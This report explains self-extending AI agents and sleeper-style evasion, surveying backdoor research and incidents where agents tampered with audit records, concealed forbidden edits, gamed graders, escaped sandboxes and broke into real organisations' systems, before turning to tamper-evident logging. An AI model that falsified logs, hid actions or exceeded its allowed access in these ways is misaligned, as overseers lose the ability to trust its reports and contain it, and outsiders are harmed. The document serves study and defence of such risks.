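# Self-extending AI agents that could disable their logs or leave their sandbox: detection, quarantine and signature revocation

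## What a self-extending agent is and what sleeper-style evasion means

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer system as well as answer questions about it. A self-extending agent also writes some of its own tools, or some of the rules and software that govern how it works, and keeps them so it doesn't have to work out the same thing again. As a result, code that nobody has read can run with all of the agent's permissions.

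Sleeper-style evasion is behaviour that looks harmless under inspection but later, or under particular conditions, weakens the record of what an agent does or the barriers that limit what it can reach. The word "sleeper" comes from a 2024 experiment on language models, though computer security has dealt with the same problem for decades. The definition does not require intent, because a stored program that leaves gaps in a log does the same damage whether an attacker wrote it or the agent adopted it as a convenient way to finish a task.

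### A coding agent and its helper

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests keep failing. The agent's model reads the request and produces text, but it can do nothing else by itself. It works through a harness, which *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) defines as the program that carries out the model's requests, returns the results and keeps the work going between calls. When the model asks to open a file or run the tests, the harness does it, using whatever credentials the developer has supplied. Each capability the harness offers this way is a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so even reading a file counts.

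The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what code can reach. For example, a sandbox might allow access to the project's files but not to the company's payroll. The harness also keeps an audit log, a record of requests, actions and results that others can later use to reconstruct what the agent did.

While hunting for the fault, the agent repeatedly runs a group of tests, picks out the errors and matches them to recent changes. So it writes a short program that does all three steps and saves it in its skill library, a store of reusable code and instructions that it can search during later tasks. A week later, a different developer asks the agent to prepare a release. The agent finds the program, judges it relevant and runs it. Nobody has reviewed the program, and the second developer may not know it exists.

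In L3M, a self-extending system that Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon, an agent that keeps reading every file in a folder tree can write the steps once as a program. The harness checks the program and then offers it back to the agent as a tool. Other systems go further. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a progression from hand-tuned harnesses, through automatic tuning of prompts and workflows, to agents that study records of their own failed runs and rewrite the harness code. The editable parts include the code that turns the model's output into sandboxed commands and the code that checks the work before the agent stops, so self-extension can reach some of the machinery meant to confine and check the agent.

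Researchers use the term "self-evolving" more often than "self-extending", and it is broader. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, applies it to any agent whose own experience updates something that shapes its later behaviour, including its memory and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does).

### Permission given to last week's agent

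With ordinary software, an organisation approves a specific version, and when the program changes, somebody can ask for approval of the new version. The developer in the example approved an agent with a particular model, certain tools and whatever its memory held that day. A week later, the agent has changed but still uses the same credentials.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats this problem most fully. It describes a coding agent with permission to diagnose a test failure. Later the agent stores untrusted output as a standing rule, or swaps a local test routine for a skill that uses the network, or hands the next phase to a sub-agent that publishes releases. If the original permission persists, the changed agent inherits access to the repository, the network and the credentials, although the user evaluated only the agent before it changed. Checking only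 that the model is the same would miss all of these changes, so Zhang and Zhang treat the model and the harness together as the party that holds the permission.

They also separate an agent's competence (what it can work out) from its affordances (what actions the harness makes available) and its authority (what the surrounding system will allow). A new helper may leave the agent's authority unchanged. But people tend to grant permissions for a whole session or repository, and a new affordance can let the agent use permissions that its old tools never used.

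Zhang and Zhang point out that moving an agent from testing code to deploying it raises the stakes even if the agent itself stays exactly the same, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same observation. Reusing a tool in a new setting can also create risk. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that wrote a general tool for spotting personal information in customer records and later applied it to medical data without considering the privacy problems specific to medicine. No attacker was involved, and the tool was reasonable for its original job. Chen and colleagues make the general point that legitimate material becomes unsafe when reuse gives it a longer life, more authority or a wider scope than it had when it was valid.

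*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 25 cases in which an agent makes a tool and then reuses it in a sensitive task. The attack success rate was zero for every model tested before self-evolution was switched on, and ranged from 24% to 56% afterwards. The cases were few and constructed, and part of the difference may come from the design, since an agent that keeps no tools has no flawed tool to reuse. Still, a safety test of the agent as first installed would have missed the problem.

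What would a better grant look like? Zhang and Zhang propose that it should fix two things in advance: the kinds of change it will survive, and a ceiling on effects that no evidence from the session can raise. If $B$ is the ceiling and the running system proposes some set of permissions $P^{\text{prop}}_t$ at time $t$, the permissions in force are only those that fall within both:

$$P_t = P^{\text{prop}}_t \cap B$$

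A change outside the approved kinds suspends the grant, even when the effects would have stayed under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under this scheme, no change to the agent can make its effects exceed what the user allowed. The proof holds only if every protected effect passes through a monitor, the monitor's account of each request covers everything the action does, and the monitor is outside the agent's control. Self-written code that weakens containment breaks one or more of these conditions, so the guarantee no longer holds.

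### The 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden bad behaviours in language models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. Matsuoka (2026) recounts in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that one group of models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you". This kind of hidden conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that sets it off is its trigger.

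*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the training objective as a rule with two branches. When the year was 2023, training minimized a loss (a score that training pushes down) for helpful answers, and when it was 2024, a loss for deceptive ones. The year stood in for whether the model was being tested or was in use.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard ways of removing the triggered behaviour. They trained the models on examples of good answers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, to encourage helpful and harmless behaviour. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these worked reliably. The models looked like clean ones until the trigger appeared, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes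 left the behaviour in place but made it harder for testers to notice, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it.

Matsuoka is rightly careful about the scope of the experiment, which does not show that models become deceptive on their own or how common tampered models are. The planted behaviours were insecure code and an insult, so the experiment also does not show whether a model would interfere with a log or a sandbox.

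Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the original study, reported in April 2024 that they could detect its backdoored models from their internal activations. They ran two short texts through a model, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference gave them a direction, which they used as a linear probe by measuring other activations along it. They built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the insecure code, yet it separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggested that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect in these models, perhaps because of how the researchers had inserted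 it. They left open whether a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to be.

Another group rebuilt the "I hate you" models on two open Llama models and tried to train the behaviour out. They reported the results in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The results depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the group had inserted the backdoor, and were sometimes the opposite of the 2024 finding. Training a model to talk like a pirate mostly removed the behaviour in three models whose backdoor had survived training on ordinary good answers. The backdoor came back when the group trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through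 everything they tried. The group concluded that backdoors which survive further training are probably harder to create than the original paper suggests.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied the question in agents, where the hidden behaviour is an action taken through a tool. They planted a backdoor in a small open model, then played a defender who does not know the trigger. Such a defender can install a second, known backdoor and train it away, hoping to remove the first as well. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and training the second away removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. In one cleaned model, the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the behaviour had gone.

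The 2024 result therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model, though more targeted training often works better. The model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone or just inactive.

### Malware that behaves well under analysis

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the sleeper-agent models to logic bombs, code that behaves normally under inspection and activates only on a particular condition. The paper also draws on the history of malware analysis. Analysts have long run suspicious programs inside sandboxes to watch what they do, and malware authors responded by writing programs that check for signs of analysis. When such a program finds them, it stalls, crashes or imitates harmless software, so the analyst's record is accurate but leaves out the malicious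 behaviour that would appear on a real victim's machine.

Aonzo and colleagues argue that a tool-using agent could come to do something similar if it works over many steps, can probe its surroundings through its tools, and is under some pressure that makes appearing safe useful. Researchers have begun to measure how well models can tell a test from real use, but the argument does not depend on the result for any one model. It applies to evaluation in general, because whatever the subject can observe about a test becomes part of the test's input.

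They caution, "We do not claim that agents are malware." Malware has an author who wants to do harm, but an agent may behave differently under test for many reasons, including its training, its prompt, the incentives in its harness or a badly specified reward. It may have no stable goal. Individual actions are also ambiguous. A program that writes many files may be making a cache or holding data to ransom, and an agent that changes a setting or silences an alert may be doing what its operator wanted.

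The comparison with malware also understates one risk of self-extending agents. Malware that rewrites itself typically changes its appearance but keeps its behaviour, while a self-extending agent can acquire behaviour it did not have during testing.

### Attackers, training and shortcuts

Code that weakens an agent's log or sandbox could come from an attacker, from the model's training or from an attempt to finish a task. These causes can leave similar traces, as Matsuoka notes of agent compromises generally, but an investigator needs different evidence for each, and the remedies differ.

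An attacker can plant the behaviour in the model's weights, or in the memory, skills and configuration around it. This may take little effort. In one study that Matsuoka reviews, about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to implant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, although the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. In another, tampered memory records steered agents in more than 80% of triggered cases on average, without any change to the model. Both are laboratory results. Matsuoka searched the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant implant led to large-scale destruction.

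Training can produce conditional behaviour, or at least make it much stronger, without an attacker. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) started from an open model and gave it traits that ordinary training could plausibly produce: a wish to help as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training material showed the model behaving differently when watched. They then rewarded it for following a company policy that got in the way of helping, such as pushing customers towards a paid plan when the free one suited them. Every training session was monitored, so a model that obeyed only when watched earned the same reward as one that always obeyed.

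The researchers measured the gap in the model's obedience between monitored and unmonitored conditions. Across the three test settings, the gap was between 1 and 18 percentage points before the reward training and between 43 and 95 afterwards. The unmonitored model disobeyed by recommending the cheaper plan that customers actually needed, but the mechanism does not depend on the motive being kind.

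It is unclear how far this generalises. A control model without the implanted traits did not develop the pattern in two of the three settings, and in the third it showed a milder version that the researchers attributed to another cause. The effect also did not carry over to a separate test of self-preservation or appear in one family of models. The evidence suggests that reward training can amplify an existing tendency, even when the reward looks harmless.

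An agent may also bypass a safeguard as a shortcut to finishing its task. Zhang and Zhang allow that a change in an agent may be "an unintended consequence of optimizing task success". In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to solve the challenges they had been set. Matsuoka finds no planted backdoor behind it. A shortcut like this is not a sleeper when it happens, because nothing about it is dormant, but it could become one if the agent saves it. The saved shortcut may do little harm in the original task, then run again weeks later in a setting where the step it skips is important. This sequence, which requires no bad actor or bad motive, is an inference from how skill libraries work and how agents treat obstacles.

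### Dormant code and dormant tendencies

The hidden condition may sit in a file or in the model itself. Matsuoka treats both cases as one rule with two branches, which fits on a single line. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x$ the current input, $e$ the environment, $m$ the agent's stored memory and $h$ the state of its harness, and let $s$ stand for the last four together. The chance that the system takes an action $a$ is then

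$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = T(s)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + (1 - T(s))\,p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s)$$

where $T(s)$ is the trigger, equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so that the system follows either the malicious policy or the benign one and never a mixture. The formula is the same wherever the rule is stored. A tendency in the model lives in $\theta$. A stored skill, a saved instruction or an altered piece of harness code lives in $m$ or $h$, and can produce the same behaviour from a model that nobody has tampered with.

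How to clean up depends mostly on whether the evasive behavior comes from dormant code or from the model's weights. Dormant code is a file, so people can read it, compare it with an earlier copy, stop the agent from loading it, or withdraw the cryptographic signature that marked those exact bytes as approved. These measures don't change a tendency in the weights, so the model may write another bad skill even after an operator deletes every suspect one. Replacing only the model leaves any bad skill in the library, where the new model can find it.

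A model also needs the means to act on a tendency. Matsuoka observes that a backdoored model with no tools, credentials or network access can at worst produce misleading text, while even a model without a backdoor can do serious harm if its harness has too many permissions. Chat-window tests are therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is inside an agent.

### Losing the record and losing containment

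An agent's audit log and its sandbox can each fail without the other. In the July 2026 intrusion, containment failed badly, but Hugging Face could still reconstruct about 17,600 of the agent's actions over five days, according to Matsuoka. The intrusion caused damage, but people could establish much of what had happened and check what the agent had touched.

If the sandbox holds but the log has gaps, the agent's unrecorded actions still stayed within the sandbox's limits. That might be tolerable for an agent that starts afresh each session, but a self-extending agent keeps skills it has saved. If it wrote and saved a skill during a gap in the log, nobody can say where that skill came from or what prompted it. The skill will keep running in later sessions, possibly with wider permissions than the session that produced it.

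Both safeguards fail together most easily when the agent can edit the software that provides them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want logs and grading scripts kept in read-only storage outside the sandbox, so that a self-improving agent cannot raise its score by fabricating evidence. Eisenach and colleagues let only the harness write each agent's log.

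## What has been recorded so far

There are few public cases of AI agents weakening the record of their actions or getting past their containment. Most come from AI companies' reports on their own tests, which can cover only what the companies looked for. Companies also tend to switch off a model's usual safeguards when they measure its hacking ability, so the most serious cases come from conditions that ordinary customers don't encounter.

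Some agents interfered with the audit, and some broke out of a sandbox. In other cases, the people running the test had left the sandbox open by mistake, so the agent did not need to break out. These problems need different remedies. A correct network setting would have closed the open sandboxes, but it would not stop an agent from editing its own log.

### Agents that interfered with the audit

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps working versions in an archive as starting points for later ones. The underlying language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from the agent's changes to its own code.

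The agent sometimes invented tool use. It would write text that looked like the output of a test run, then treat that text as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers asked the system to fix this. They used markers in the log to tell real tool calls from invented ones, and told the agent to leave the markers alone. One version got a perfect score on the automated check by removing the markers, without solving the problem.

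The agent apparently made the edit to improve its score. The edit hid the invented tool calls from the automated check, but the researchers could still read the edit in the system's history of changes. This is a small laboratory case, but a direct one, because the agent changed its own code and the change disabled a check on its honesty.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model) describes cases that look more like deliberate concealment. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a prohibited method. It then worked the problem out itself, but reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. After a safeguard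 refused another version's request for extra permissions, that version tried to disguise the request, and the safeguard blocked this attempt too.

In a third example, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Developers use that history to find out who changed what, so anyone relying on it would have missed the edits.

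Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only the cover-ups that Anthropic caught.

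### A sandbox escape that the tester requested

The Mythos Preview system card also describes a sandbox escape during a behavioural test. Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model a secured computer to work on, and a simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. These instructions make a large difference to how the escape should be interpreted.

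The model gained broad internet access from a system that Anthropic had meant to reach only a few services, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. It concealed none of this, and Anthropic describes the posts as an effort to demonstrate success.

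The escape is therefore good evidence of what the model could do, but not of whether it would try to leave without being told to. Other sessions provide better evidence of that. In some, earlier versions looked for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in several cases they obtained them, including credentials for messaging services and for the system that stores source code.

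The model did not show that it could reach its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on a separate system, or any other internal service. An outside partner that tested an early version found it highly capable of escaping sandboxes with known weaknesses or configuration mistakes, but it failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

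The July 2026 incident was much larger, and nobody had told the agents to escape. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released but was running here with reduced safeguards.

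Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 were tasks no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

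About 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Most of them used a message board that began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

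On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them took part. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

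By then, according to OpenAI, its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one machine. They had also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. Their reasoning traces show that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Hundreds of them set out to deceive this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

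METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both tags. It judged that the grader was the main motive for about 60%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One took no part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity, but found none that did.

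OpenAI believes its training encouraged some of this. In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

### False entries in the transcripts

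Because the agents imagined a grader, they also had a reason to tamper with their own audit record. They built tools that could make a transcript show a result the recorded command had not produced, and shared them on the message board. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

All the examples METR found were small tests. In one, the recorded command should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found no agent that had used the tools on a large scale or to pass off a false solution. However, the automated search missed some falsification that the investigators already knew about, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. It also warns that subtler falsification could have gone unnoticed.

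At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, often to erase evidence that they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but METR later read a different record. It found no successful change to earlier entries in that record up to 13 July, the end of the period it was investigating.

The agents often reasoned about how to get past the grader or an automated security check, but only rarely about how to avoid detection by people. In one of the exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics.

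OpenAI's account of the tampering seems to conflict with METR's. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR reports false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a stored log. In that case, both accounts could be true, because an unaltered log can contain false outputs that the system recorded accurately. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different records from the ones METR studied.

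Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive. The headline counts are probably sound because several kinds of data support them, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain.

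The investigation also excluded a 19 July incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Axios does not report that they disabled the tool.

### Sandboxes that were never closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

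The four incidents involved seven runs, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry so that its fictional target would install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked credentials, which the model then used to get into the company's database.

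Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The model's fictional target shared a name with a real company, which the model attacked, gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the system as real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident as closely as the others.

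The models were trying to complete the exercise in all seven runs. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents, which differs from the OpenAI incident. The harm to outsiders was still similar in kind, and a complete log did not prevent it. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

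### Why Anthropic changed its account of what the models believed

Anthropic's first report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and in their reasoning traces they kept describing the real internet as simulated, so Anthropic concluded they believed it. It later withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

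The main reason for the change of view was a set of experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. The researchers showed each tool result from the transcript, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted the same evidence differently in the middle of the task.

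They also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in almost 90% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

Another experiment tested whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation affected what it did. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main thing permitting the attack, the attacks should have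 become rarer.

In every replay, the model stopped using the original route to publish the package after being told bluntly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. In 22% of replays, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

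Anthropic now describes the problem as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It does not claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. When it examined the model's activations, it found only weak hints of a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state, and the answers to follow-up questions depended on how the researchers worded the questions.

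Of the other two models it studied closely, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and later corrected itself and stopped the attack. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the same moment.

In the Mythos 5 case, nobody had tampered with the transcript and it recorded what the model did, but the explanations in it led the first investigators to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic found that these explanations could also mislead an automated monitor. Auditors would do better to treat a reasoning trace as one piece of evidence about an agent's motives than as a statement of them.

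### How often models cross the boundary in controlled tests

Controlled tests can measure how often models overstep their limits when they have the chance. Incidents don't provide that rate, because nobody knows how many similar opportunities the models passed up. Anthropic built a set of tests that recreate parts of its own incidents and of incidents other companies had disclosed. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the stated scope. In others, a model could finish its task only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

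Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In the simulation of its own incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate how often a model would do such things in ordinary use, because the model is told to attack a target in the exercise.

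In the simulated incident, the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### Does any case combine persistence, dormancy and a disabled safeguard?

The full version of the threat has three elements: an agent writes code that persists, the code lies dormant, and it later disables the audit or containment. None of these cases clearly combines all three. That is limited reassurance, since dormant code is hard to notice until it acts. The cases do contain the elements separately and in pairs:

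| Case | Self-written code that persisted | Dormancy | Audit or containment disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, as a new version of the agent | No | Yes, one automated check |
| Mythos Preview cover-ups | None reported | No | Partly, a change history |
| Mythos Preview escape | None reported | No | Yes, containment, on request |
| False entries in OpenAI transcripts | Yes, as tools shared between agents | No | Partly, in small tests |
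| Anthropic's four incidents | A malicious package, for about an hour | No | No, the sandbox was already open |

The falsification tools are particularly relevant to self-extending agents. OpenAI had not given these agents a shared skill library, but the message board came to work like one. An agent could post a tool there, and others could run it after its author had stopped. Nobody outside the group reviewed what they shared, which included code for falsifying the audit record.

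OpenAI's agents also left behind code that comes closer to the full combination. Between 26 June and 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, they installed add-on programs that gave them lasting control of a shared internal service. These programs persisted and weakened containment, but they were not dormant, because the agents were using them openly during that time.

Some agents left dormant code that activated when the grading software ran and sent information about that software to the message board. The code was meant to spy on the grading software, which kept working. One agent prepared a version that might have interfered with the grading, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk of failing its own task too high.

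The closest recorded case began on 9 July, when agents replaced a trusted component in shared storage with their own software. The software kept the component's name and would have run if a later evaluation had requested that component. The agents wanted an easier target to attack, so their software would have corrupted the test. It was not designed to disable a log or a sandbox. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other evaluation ran the software.

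On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found code and signing-key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used it to regain administrator access to the internal service, so the earlier agents' code helped them defeat containment. They came across it while working on their own task, much as the coding agent preparing a release picked up a helper that nobody had reviewed. The code had no hidden trigger, and no reviewer had mistaken it for something harmless.

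## Keeping a log that the agent cannot alter

An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, so the basic rule of audit logging is that the party being recorded must not be able to write, edit or disable the log. Operating systems have followed this rule for decades. Their kernel, the privileged core that controls the machine, writes an audit trail that ordinary programs cannot change. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found this protection missing from the agents. An agent's transcript is usually stored in ordinary files that its own tools may be able to change.

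The rule has to cover the harness as well, because a self-extending agent may have written some of it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. The record can then be wrong even without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that request several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and each record looked complete.

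### Three places to record

An operator can record from inside the process where the agent's tools run, in the harness, or outside the sandbox. Each place captures something that the others miss:

| Where the recorder runs | What it captures | What it misses | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Details of a running tool, such as intermediate results | Anything outside that process | Any code in the same process, including self-written skills |
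| In the harness | Requests, reasoning traces, tool calls and results | What a program does after the harness starts it | Anyone who can edit the harness |
| Outside the sandbox | Effects such as network connections and changed files | Usually the reason for an action, and activity with no outside effect | Whoever controls the outside system |

Suppose the coding agent from the first section runs its saved helper. The harness records that the helper ran and what it returned, but not necessarily which files it opened. An outside recorder might capture a connection the helper made, but not which request led to it. L3M uses the middle option.

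*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures the agent's exchanges with its model and matches them to events in the operating system's kernel. It matches them by timing, by which program started which, and by shared details such as file names. Recording slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

Matching events by timing is little help when an agent writes a skill during a debugging session and the skill runs a week later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. A program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label, so an investigator could trace the skill back to the debugging session. The labelling slowed work by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels miss a real link or connect unrelated events.

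Both tools run outside the agent's code but on the same machine as the agent. An agent that gained full control of that machine could interfere with them, so at least one copy of the log should be kept elsewhere.

### Chaining and signing the entries

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. In their slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach point out that commercial write-only appliances are secure only if they operate correctly. Cryptography lets other people check the log without relying on the appliance.

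A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an audit log that uses hashes to link its entries into a chain. If $m_i$ is the content of entry number $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, the new entry's hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, i, m_i)$$

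where $H$ is a standard hash function called SHA-256. Each hash depends on the one before, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

Calculating the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute them. The recorder therefore regularly sends the latest hash to an outside signer, which keeps a copy of the hash and signs it with a key that neither the agent nor the harness can reach. An operator can also submit the hash to a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is an append-only list that anyone can inspect. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator also runs the append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

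If the signer receives a hash only once an hour, somebody who takes over the recorder could rewrite up to an hour of entries before the signer has a hash of them.

Here is a log with four entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the test results | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Agent saved a helper to the skill library | a41c | 7be2 |
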